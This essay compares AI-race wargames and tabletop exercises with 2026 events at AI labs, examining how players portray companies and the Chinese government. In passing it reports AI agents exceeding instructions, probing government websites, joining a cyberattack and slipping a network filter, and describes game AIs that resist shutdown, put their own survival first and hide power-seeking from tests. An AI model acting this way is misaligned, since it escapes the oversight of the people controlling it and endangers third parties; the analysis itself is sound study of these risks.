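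The company teams often talked about safety. They lobbied both governments, including the one on the other side of the race, about the importance of AI and of making it safe. Sometimes they also assigned researchers to safety projects or founded a joint safety organisation with a government. Meanwhile, they poached each other's researchers and favoured projects that would speed up later research. As the most advanced AI came within reach, they put most of their effort into developing it and hurried to do the missing safety work just before deployment. Some tried to avoid bearing the cost of safety alone by persuading governments to pay for it or to make everyone contribute.

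In the games, American companies hid more from their government than Chinese companies did from theirs, and could even break treaties. In one example, Microsoft signed a treaty not to advance AI until the safety research was finished, then secretly kept advancing it. In quite a few games, American companies agreed to build autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy, though some had refused at first.

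The rules help to explain why no team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deploying the most advanced AI over safety fears. Several teams often reached that stage together in the final turn, so a company that delayed could expect a competitor to deploy, and it had no later turn in which it might benefit from waiting. Players sometimes paused development at an earlier stage, and those games often went better. The facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic", a judgement that can now be compared with what some companies have done.

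### Which companies, and who played them

Only four of the 43 games were run for AI companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not say whether those four went differently from the rest, or whether any participants played their own employer. Most of the people portraying the companies were therefore outsiders, such as students, researchers and think-tank staff. Many were worried about AI risk, and people who worry about it often already believe that labs race each other and neglect safety. If they played the companies that way, the games alone cannot show whether the portrayal was accurate or a caricature.

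The roles were also large, established firms. The designers chose Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and start-ups entered the game only as outside shocks. The facilitators list this as a limitation because start-ups were by then making the best-performing products. By 2025, a company team could play as OpenAI or the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, according to Axios.

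Alphabet can pay for a delay out of its advertising income, while a start-up that depends on investors may not survive a long one. But a young company whose founders worry about AI may be more willing to stop than a large one with many shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the most to compare in 2026, may therefore act differently from Alphabet as players portrayed it.

### What the labs held back in 2026

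On 7 April Anthropic published a safety assessment of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and announced that it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability that would be as useful to attackers as to defenders. A footnote adds that the company's safety policy did not require the restriction.

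Anthropic still used the model. Its staff had been working with an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists its competitors Google and Microsoft among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations also received access for defensive security work. They pay for access, though Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. The arrangement is obviously attractive commercially, but at least one independent observer, Willison (2026), accepted the security argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, citing the thousands of serious vulnerabilities the model had already found. On 9 June, Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. According to mythos.one, a site that collects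 the company's announcements, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model.

OpenAI slowed down after its agents were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up, in July. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability. The company's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

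OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success.) The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers worked at a smaller scale. OpenAI wrote that the tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing as running the models being monitored.

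OpenAI announced a second pause in frontier training on 25 September, five days after a research agent got through a gap in its network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article from a Beijing business newspaper, reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and that OpenAI abandoned the training run. ChatGPT and OpenAI's API kept running throughout. In October, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that frontier training had resumed without internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published after the pause was announced, describes how the company contains and monitors its models.

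Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and publicly called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

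### How well the games match the record

The lobbying that players portray is easy to recognise. In September the heads of both labs called for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI also promises in a policy statement to press for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Yet in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that neither lab was stopping and that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

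It is harder to establish whether they also neglect safety in private. The facilitator of a game sees every company's secret research and can compare it with what that company tells the governments. Nobody outside a real lab can do this, so most of the evidence comes from what the labs choose to admit. In its August statement, OpenAI concedes that its monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools. Anthropic mentions problems in its safety processes that it found after staff had started using Mythos Preview. These are real lapses, but companies that cared only about appearances would probably not have published them.

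Robinson's criticism is valuable because someone who led the writing of a lab's safety reports can compare them with what happens inside the lab. But a "broken" culture could mean many things, and readers cannot tell from the word which tests, if any, OpenAI skipped. Coxon also accuses Anthropic, even though the company had held back a model that its own policy allowed it to release. Neither people who resign in protest nor those who stay and have shares to lose are a representative sample of a company's staff.

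Claims that American companies deceive their government are just as hard to check. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer, and it warned the agencies involved. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways* (Condon, 2026) adds that Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, believed OpenAI's agents had tried to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this. A delay of weeks or months before disclosure might mean concealment or a slow investigation.

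The games look least accurate on whether a company will bear the cost of safety alone. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run, although Anthropic had argued only days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The facilitators were probably too quick to think a pause unrealistic. The games also made governments more responsible than companies, but in September President Trump answered the talk of a slowdown by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. (Asking for a slowdown is cheap, of course, when the president has ruled one out. Trump had also just agreed with Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers.)

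OpenAI's two-week pause contradicts the players' portrayal less than it first appears to, because it would take up only about 2% of a two-year round of Intelligence Rising. A player who imagined such a pause would have had no reason to write it down as an action, so the facilitator would have recorded a company that never stopped. In a game with monthly turns, the same players might have portrayed more cautious companies.

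More importantly, a pause in training differs from the choice the facilitator offered. OpenAI stopped work on unfinished models but kept selling finished ones, and a lab can release a model late without permanently losing anything. In the game, the AI is ready, a rival may deploy its own at once, and the result could decide who holds power in the world. Neither lab has publicly faced that choice. Anthropic's April decision comes closer because the model was finished, but the company held back a product for some weeks and did not give up a decisive lead. The game also treats deployment as a single event, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to its staff and then to paying partners, and released a related model to the public later.

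OpenAI has given some indication of what it might do under pressure from a rival. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the company's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. But the promise is voluntary, and *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025) quotes another part of the policy, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would not do this lightly and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". A player who has read both passages could reasonably have OpenAI pause development of a Critical model but loosen its requirements in response to a rival's release.

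### What business research says about competitors

In *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, Edward Zajac and Max Bazerman (1991) argued that managers often fail to consider their competitors' decisions properly. For example, a manufacturer sees demand rising and builds a factory, overlooking that other manufacturers have seen the same figures and are building too. The industry can then make more than it can sell. They used the same failure to explain why companies enter markets where they cannot succeed and pay too much for other companies.

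An earlier experiment by William Samuelson and Bazerman shows how the last of these happens. Participants bid for a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. The company would be worth 50% more under the bidder's management. Only the owner knows its true value, and the owner will accept any bid that at least matches it.

Most people offered between $50 and $75, reasoning that the company was worth $50 on average to the owner and therefore $75 to them. But an owner who accepts $60 must think the shares are worth no more than $60, which makes them worth $30 on average to the owner and $45 to the bidder, who loses $15. Any accepted bid loses a quarter of its amount on average, so the best offer is nothing.

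These bidders had barely considered the owner's decision, so they were not mirror-imaging, which would have meant attributing their own values or information to the owner. A game corrects this mistake fairly easily because it is hard to forget a competitor sitting across the table. Making the competitor realistic is harder. Research on reactive egoism, to which Bazerman also contributed, suggests that managers who start thinking about a rival may quickly come to expect the worst of it.

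*Business War Games* (2008), by the consultant Benjamin Gilad, describes one way to portray a rival company. The company running the game divides its own managers into teams and assigns each team a competitor. Each team studies what is known about its competitor, then works out what the competitor's leaders want, what they believe about the industry, what strategy they are following and what they are capable of. The teams then play their competitors against a team that represents their own company.

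The question about beliefs is the most useful one here, because a competitor may act on an assumption that the players know to be false. Kent's estimators failed to allow for this when they assumed that Khrushchev understood the American mood. An Anthropic team playing OpenAI would have to ask what OpenAI thinks Anthropic is about to release, which may be wrong, and try not to use its own knowledge of the real plans.

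There is little evidence on how accurate such games are. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Gilad's book as a sign that the games have become more common, but note that practitioners write most of the literature, perhaps because few academics have access to the large companies that benefit most. In Green's account, New Zealand electricity executives played a very similar game and did not believe the result, which turned out to be right.

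### Who should play a lab

A lab's employees know things that no role brief can supply. Under OpenAI's published policy, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee provides oversight. An employee may also know how often the leaders reject recommendations and who has to be persuaded before a training run stops.

Employees also have good reasons to flatter their employer, particularly if they own shares in it or officials are watching. Some of this flattery is faithful to the role, because the real executives presumably also think well of their company. The portrayal becomes inaccurate when an employee has the company make a sacrifice that those executives would refuse. But a safety researcher who has just lost an argument about a release might portray the leadership as reckless, and someone who hopes for stricter regulation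 might do so deliberately. Confidentiality can also distort the role, because an employee who knows about an unannounced plan may avoid the most realistic move for fear of revealing it.

Gilad's method would have a competitor's staff play an AI company. They understand the technology, the consequences of a delay and the customers who might leave, and some may have worked for the company they are playing. But they do such similar work that they may simply portray their own employer. They also benefit from making the other lab look bad. If OpenAI would release a dangerous model anyway, Anthropic's staff have an excuse for releasing theirs, and OpenAI's staff could use the same excuse about Anthropic.

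Outsiders usually have less money at stake, though an investor or an official drafting a law has plenty. They rely on what the labs publish and what reporters find out, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people with only public information are likely to have a flawed picture of increasingly secretive companies. Their professions also influence what they focus on. In Intelligence Rising, players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from business or policy paid more attention to markets and regulation.

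The summer of 2026 would have been a hard test for all three groups. The Next Web describes OpenAI pausing while Anthropic carried on. A player who relied on reputation would have portrayed the opposite, because Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious lab. Considering recent events would have given a player a better chance, since OpenAI had the Hugging Face attack to answer for. The contrast was still less sharp than it seemed, because by late September, 北京商报 reports, Anthropic had suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work after incidents of its own.

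Organisers can combine these groups. They could ask a current employee, someone from a competitor and an outsider to each write down privately what the lab would do, before the three play the lab together. Labs make such decisions every few months and often announce them, so an organiser could soon find out who had been right, which is rarely possible with the Chinese government. Team members should also be able to disagree with one another, and to resign. In the games, players had companies recruit researchers and poach them from one another, but a real company can also lose the person who writes its safety reports, so a player in that role should be free to leave.

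## The AI Futures Project's exercises: changing one government's role brief

In most of the games so far, the player decided what the Chinese government was like. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has tried specifying this in the role brief. In one session of its tabletop exercise, the American government was more alarmed about AI, and more competent, than the participants expected the real one to be. In a later session, the Chinese government had those traits instead. Humans kept control of the future in the first session and lost it to AI systems in the later one.

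Organisers who write a brief like this deliberately give up role fidelity. That is more honest than a player attributing their own opinions to Beijing without saying so, because everyone can see which traits the organisers invented. But it is harder to say what we can learn about real governments from two such sessions.

### The exercise

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. The exercise is slightly older than the scenario. In *AI #92: Behind the Curve*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) describes playing an early version at a conference in November 2024.

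Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, played with about a dozen people. Their roles included a US president and a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Omega Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation from a community space in Montreal, offers the roles of the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading American lab, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. The American roles can therefore disagree with one another, but China is a single role, with no separate role for a Chinese lab. This makes Beijing look more united than it may be, even if the player knows the country well.

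In the Montreal version, play starts in January 2028, when the leading lab has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the lab's best engineers. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months, so a three- or four-hour session has six to eight turns. The facilitator, called "Reality", acts as the white cell, playing the rest of the world and rolling dice when a result is uncertain. One participant, commenting on the post *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, recalled a session of more than six hours and wished that players' inventive plans had met more faithful responses than a busy facilitator could improvise.

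The organisers ask players to act as their party realistically would, given what it knows and wants. Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI risk, played OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He gave safety less attention than he would have liked because he thought Altman would too. When he tried to warn the president, the person playing that role was too busy with geopolitics to respond. Mowshowitz was not giving Altman his own values, but his portrayal was still one outsider's guess.

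The player for China has less guidance. Omega Labs recommends reading *AI 2027* beforehand, and in that scenario Chinese spies steal an American lab's model. A player who reads it will therefore arrive with its authors' picture of Beijing. The authors, in turn, draw on what players do. When a reader asked why the scenario's dangerous AI resists its makers so little, one author replied that players had not tried the reader's suggestions in the wargames, perhaps for lack of imagination.

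Dice rolls also determine the AI systems' goals. Adler's roll gave him an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. Mowshowitz's game ended well, which he credits to a lucky roll that made the AI almost perfectly benevolent. The humans had agreed on a pause by the end, but he thought it was too loose to have saved them from a hostile AI.

### Plan A and Optimal China

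Thomas Kwa played in both sessions with an altered government. The first resembled what the project calls Plan A. The American government took the danger of losing control of AI very seriously and led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the alarmed and competent one. It considered both a catastrophe caused by AI and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The labs, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as participants expected their real counterparts to, and the AI player again drew goals ranging from friendly to hostile. This time the AI systems won easily.

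Kwa's explanation starts from what each government would get without a deal. The United States has much more computing power for AI, so it would probably win the race, at some risk of losing control of its own systems. China would probably lose to either the Americans or their AI.

In the Plan A session, the United States proposed the pause and also had the better alternative to a deal. A deal would give China a share of a future from which it would otherwise be shut out, so it had reason to accept almost any terms. China made a counterproposal but could not persuade even an economic partner like Brazil to support it, because other countries were afraid to oppose Washington.

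In the Optimal China session, China proposed a deal from the weaker position. Making China more alarmed strengthened its wish for a deal but gave it no more power to get one. It could do better safety research than the Americans and spend everything it had on catching up in computing power. But the American government was not worried about losing control and expected to win the whole race by carrying on, and China had nothing of similar value to offer.

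China's own caution could not protect it either, because much of the danger lay in American data centres. OpenAI's data centres ran about a fifth of the world's AI copies at the start of the session, and more than half at one point. The American labs tested their systems for flagrant misbehaviour, but the AI player's system sought power within some ethical limits and would not have misbehaved so openly. By the time it was highly persuasive, everyone important had AI advisers, and the AI systems exploited every quarrel between the humans.

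This is a plausible account of why the leader in a race must be the one who wants to stop. But it depends on how people played the governments whose briefs had not changed. In the first session, someone had to judge that Beijing would accept a pause on American terms. A real Chinese leadership might fear that inspectors were spies, or that Washington would keep a secret programme, and prefer to race from behind. A Western player who has Beijing accept because any share of the future is better than none may be mirror-imaging, even though the organisers had openly changed only the American brief.

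Likewise, the second result depends on the United States turning China down. President Trump's refusal in September 2026 to put "brakes" on AI makes that easy to believe. Kwa's argument also depends on the leading lab not caring about the risk. That is harder to believe, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slowdown that same month.

### Whether China could have done better

Kokotajlo agreed that China was in a difficult position but thought it could have played more boldly. He wanted to try the scenario again with a China that pushed much harder for a deal early on.

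Play began only about nine months before superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities at nearly everything. Each turn covered one to three months, so the Chinese player had between three and nine turns to persuade Washington, win allies and agree on inspections. A government as alarmed and competent as the brief required would presumably have started this work years earlier, but the player had to take over one that had done too little.

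The same late start would suit an alarmed American government better, because it can slow the race considerably by holding back its own labs, while China has to persuade the United States to slow down. If both sessions had begun three years before superintelligence, China might have used the time to build more data centres or gather support from other countries, but it might equally have fallen further behind.

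Kokotajlo's objection also points to a limit of role briefs. A player told that their government fears AI can act on that at once, but a player told that their government is highly competent still has to come up with the good ideas such a government would have. Adler had the same trouble playing the AI, since he expected a real superintelligence to make better plans than his. If a more inventive player could have won as China, the result partly reflects the ability of the person who played it and is weaker evidence about China's position.

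After missiles destroyed data centres during the session, Taiwan's chip factories became more important because their monthly output was now a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. A bold player in Beijing's role could have offered to leave the island alone in return for a pause, or threatened it. Either move might have persuaded Washington to negotiate, though the threat might also have started a war.

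### What else differed between the two sessions

The brief in Optimal China made Beijing concerned about safety, so readers know that this concern was an assumption and can ask what followed from it. In Intelligence Rising, Beijing's concern about safety may only have reflected the players' own worries.

The different endings still can't be attributed to the brief alone. If humans had an even chance of winning whatever the briefs said, two sessions would still produce a win under Plan A and a loss under Optimal China one time in four. The AI player also drew new goals each time, and Mowshowitz's game shows how much that can matter. A firm pause should make the draw less important, since it stops the AI from becoming powerful enough to act on its goals, but the draw could still have made one session much easier than the other.

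The choice of players may also have affected the outcome. Kwa was bound by a confidentiality rule and did not reveal his own role or name the other players, so readers cannot know whether the same person played China twice or whether anyone involved had studied the country. Mowshowitz had heard that the game went rather hopefully the one time people with something like a national security background played it. This is hearsay about a single session, but it is a reason to expect different groups to reach different endings.

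The two briefs also differed in more than which government feared AI. The alarmed United States was to lead an international agreement, so the organisers had already decided part of the outcome they were testing. The alarmed China had a second aim, preventing American dominance, which could have made its proposals harder for Washington to accept. A faithful swap would have given China only the fear of AI, or made the Americans equally determined to prevent Chinese dominance.

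The project is aware of this difficulty in its written work. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) makes two deliberate changes to *AI 2027*: the leading American lab has close competitors, and its dangerous AI resists being shut down. It keeps the same dates because changing too much at once "would muddy the analysis". But it also makes AI slightly easier to control, the American government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important. An author controls every event in a scenario and still made more than two changes, so a facilitator with a dozen improvising players has little hope of keeping to two in a single pair of sessions.

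### Ideal governments and forecasts

The project uses scenarios both to predict and to recommend. It described *AI 2027* as an attempt at predictive accuracy and said that it was not recommending what happens in the scenario. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A in full and is "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

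Each role in a game needs the same distinction. Realistic roles are for exploring what a government would probably do, while ideal roles are for exploring what would follow if it behaved as the organisers would like. The two Kwa sessions mixed these, with one ideal government among parties who were supposed to be realistic.

The obvious mistake is to hear that humans won easily under Plan A and become more confident that humans will win. The authors themselves do not expect the plan to happen. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, report that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Kokotajlo also cites a chance of about 15% that everything ends in catastrophe even if the governments adopt it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives a slightly lower range of 3–15%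 for Plan A itself, and notes the authors' estimate that such an agreement has a 48% chance of collapsing or being seriously weakened within ten years. Taking the higher range with that estimate, the chance that governments make such a deal and keep it in good order for a decade is only about 3–10%. (These numbers are judgements and may move quickly. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reports that Kokotajlo had already revised his view of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan.)

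Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. This seems too strong, because a test that assumes ideal leaders is still useful: if a plan fails even with them, it isn't worth years of lobbying. But the objection does apply to the other roles. An American president would become so alarmed only after something like a serious accident or a run of frightening test results, and the Chinese government would hear about it too. A game that changes the American government and leaves everyone else as they are today may describe a situation that is very unlikely to arise.

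For the same reason, Optimal China may be too gloomy. If evidence of danger were strong enough to convince the Chinese leadership, some of it would probably reach Washington. The session's premise is that only the Chinese leadership would be convinced. That is possible, since Washington might dismiss Chinese warnings as a trick to slow the United States down, but the premise is as much about the United States as about China.

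"Optimal" also means optimal by the organisers' standards. The Chinese government in the brief shares the AI safety community's main fear and treats the loss of human control as unacceptable. A Chinese official asked to describe an ideal Chinese AI policy might put economic growth, social stability or independence from American chips first. The brief would be mirror-imaging if people used it to describe what a sensible Chinese government would naturally want. It is harmless as long as they remember that it is meant to test a plan.

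### A design for repeated runs

The two sessions are half of an experiment. With two governments and two briefs for each, there are four combinations to run:

| | China as expected | China alarmed and competent |
|---|---|---|
| **US as expected** | Baseline, missing from the pair | Optimal China: AI systems won |
| **US alarmed and competent** | Plan A: humans won | Both governments alarmed, missing from the pair |

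The baseline matters most because without it nobody can say whether an alarmed China made the outcome worse, made no difference, or delayed a defeat. The fourth combination would show whether China's attitude matters once Washington wants a pause. If the humans do equally well with either version of China, the success of Plan A doesn't depend much on which of the two is the more accurate portrayal.

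The altered briefs should use the same wording for both countries and leave out any instruction to lead an agreement. Organisers could assign roles at random, keep the starting date and resources fixed, and hide each government's brief from the other players, since real governments cannot read each other's instructions. They could also draw ten sets of AI goals in advance and use each set once in every combination, so that no combination gets more favourable goals by chance. A second facilitator who has not seen the briefs could rule on the players' written actions.

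*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a comparison that comes closer to this. Two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one run by AI, received the same briefing and faced the same China team in the same Taiwan crisis. The people kept raising the stakes and signalling that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. Using the same China team removes one important source of variation, but each version was run only once, so the difference could still owe much to chance.

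Ten runs of each combination would be enough to detect a large effect. If the humans won eight of ten games under one brief and two of ten under another, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction only about one time in a hundred. With five runs of each, a gap of four wins to one would come up by luck about one time in ten. Running each combination ten times would take forty full sessions, nearly as many as the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran in four years, with 480 player places to fill.

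A shorter game would be easier to run. Six people playing the two governments and a leading lab could negotiate for an hour, and the organisers could record when each side made an offer, what it offered and whether the other accepted. Kwa's explanation is about bargaining, so these records would test it more directly than the final outcome would. Organisers could then start some runs nine months before superintelligence and others three years before, to see whether the extra time gives a bold China the chance that Kokotajlo thinks it missed. In *Help the AI 2027 Team Make an Online AGI Wargame* (2025), the project looks for a developer to build an online version in which language models could play the other characters. Hundreds of runs would then be practical, but their results would depend on how the models portray China.

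All of these runs would still compare an ideal China with the China that Western players expect. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, acknowledges that the team knows much more about AI than about its politics, and asks people who understand the politics to work out how the Chinese Communist Party would respond to such a deal. Several specialists could each use that work to write a third brief independently. If players using those briefs often refused the terms that China accepted in Kwa's first session, *Plan A* would need better terms or an explanation of how Washington could pause without Beijing.

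## RAND's exercises and models, where nobody plays the rival in person

An organiser who doubts that any Western player can portray Beijing may leave the role out. RAND, an American research organisation, has no China role in its "Day After AGI" exercises. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, although experts disagree about the definition.) The players act as senior American officials, and their picture of China comes only from the scenario and what they already believe.

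RAND has run these exercises far more often than the Intelligence Rising facilitators ran theirs. RAND's Rich Girven said the team had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since put the number in the hundreds.

Leaving out the role of Xi Jinping avoids an amateur portrayal of him, but someone still has to decide what China does. The scenario's writers decide part of it before the session, and the American players fill in the rest when they guess at Beijing's intentions. Mirror-imaging can enter at both points, and it is harder to notice because nobody in the room is responsible for portraying China or can be questioned about the portrayal.

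### Four sessions of Robot Insurgency

A Day After session lasts two hours, requires no preparation and has 10 to 16 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions that used the same scenario, the first in spring 2025. The players formed the Principals Committee, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The organisers asked only for "light roleplay", meaning that players should keep the duties of their office in mind without imitating anyone who had held it.

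Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official, two senior analysts and nine junior ones. RAND chose players for their experience of AI policy and national security. It did not select for knowledge of China, though some of the officials may well have had it.

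In the first turn, the players learn that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody tells the players who is responsible. In all four sessions they discussed the likely culprit, and their advice depended heavily on whom they blamed:

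| Suspected attacker | Preferred American response | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before it spreads | Necessary partner |

The players recognised that these responses were incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. Several players across the four sessions therefore suggested that the government invest more in quickly tracing AI-enabled attacks.

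That is sensible advice, but because the players had to guess, much depended on their picture of China. A player who thinks Beijing is cautious will notice that the attacks are worldwide, doubt that China would harm so many of its own customers, and suspect someone else. One who thinks Beijing is waiting for a chance to take Taiwan will see an obvious motive. Without evidence about the attacker, no one can show that either player is wrong.

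The players who blamed China also assumed that an attack on American infrastructure would be a prelude to a move somewhere else, much as many Taiwan wargames open with a Chinese strike on American forces. The experts at Syracuse gave up that assumption after two days of planning as Beijing. An attack by Chinese software could also be an accident at a Chinese lab, and the Robot Insurgency players asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

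If the attacks are worldwide, China has probably been hit too, and its officials are probably wondering whether Washington is to blame. They would have some reason to suspect it, since an American lab's agents were involved in the real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. American forces moving towards Taiwan would seem to confirm the suspicion. Someone playing Beijing would probably point this out within minutes, but without that player, a committee of Americans has to think of it unprompted.

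The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through computer systems everywhere and have begun to take over factories. Every group now called international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought that a back channel to Beijing, set up in advance, would help. (Such a channel may be easier to arrange now. Prospects for talks on AI have improved since the two countries' leaders discussed the subject in May 2026, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).)

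But nobody played China at the other end of the channel. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the news of the rogue agents arrives regardless of what the committee recommended a week earlier. A group that had advised the president to treat China as an enemy could then ask it for help, with no Chinese player there to bring up the previous week. Organisers could easily fix this by having a China specialist answer as China for the last ten minutes. Better still, two specialists who disagree could each give the committee an answer.

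The players recommended some steps that would be worth taking whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. These recommendations are the most reliable results of the four sessions because they don't depend on how well the players understood China.

RAND may rerun the scenario with a new capability that lets players trace the attack quickly. This would show how useful the capability is, but it would also hide the players' assumptions about China, because they would no longer have to guess who was responsible. Organisers could still record those assumptions by asking each player, before any discussion, to write down how likely it is that China carried out the attack, and why. The exercises are better suited to studying how American officials and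 analysts imagine the Chinese government than to studying China, and over hundreds of sessions these answers would give organisers an unusually good record of it.

### When the script decides what China wants

Robot Insurgency left China's conduct open, but the Two Moonshots scenario settled it in the opening briefing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions that began with American intelligence reporting that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked for direct government support.

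The writers gave the Chinese leadership an aim that several American labs openly declare. That may be accurate, or it may be mirror-imaging. CNAS treats as an open question whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI rather than spreading useful but less capable AI through its economy. The players examined whether China's timetable was technically believable. They had less reason to ask whether Chinese leaders would want such a programme, because the intelligence agencies had already told them that China had decided to pursue one.

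With China's decision fixed, the players' advice varied with their beliefs about the technology. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses and gave more serious thought to options that could destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Two players could therefore share the same picture of China and still disagree over whether to race. A better portrayal of China would not have settled their disagreement, though it might have shown the second group whether an understanding was possible.

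Organisers can reasonably include a Chinese moonshot without thinking it likely, because governments prepare for many things that never happen. Girven says the series aims for preparedness, not prediction. But a busy official may later remember the $200 billion programme as something RAND expected, just as readers of a CIA red team's memo can forget that it was meant to provoke thought.

Running the scenario again does not reduce this kind of error. Green's results improved when he combined many role-plays of the same dispute, probably because different groups made different mistakes. But six groups given the same briefing about China will all share any mistake in it. The organisers would have to vary the briefing instead. In some sessions China could spend the $200 billion on putting existing AI into factories and hospitals, and in others the intelligence agencies could disagree about what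 the money was for. If the players recommended an American crash programme in every version, the Chinese moonshot was not the reason.

The same issue arises in a later scenario about biological weapons, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), which reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular threats, and when to threaten retaliation. They could not discover that a frightened government might prefer to stay out of the race, because others' decision to join it was part of the scenario.

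RAND has also designed a game with a live opponent. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (April 2026) presents Breakwater, in which two players act as rival AI powers. Unlike in the Principals Committee, each player faces someone who can refuse an offer or take advantage of a concession. If the two sides have the same resources, choices and ways to win, such a game can show how rivalry affects any two powers, but calling one of them China adds nothing. If the sides differ, its designers have already decided what is distinctive about China, and players will discover the consequences of that decision.

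### Two countries with the same preferences

Formal models of the AI race have no human players. The modeller writes down what each country can do and how much it values each possible result, then calculates what a rational government would choose. The modeller expresses assumptions about what China wants as numbers, called payoffs.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also published by RAND, models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated approach to AGI. Accelerating means moving faster and giving less attention to reducing risks. The countries choose at the same time, without knowing each other's decision, and exactly one develops AGI.

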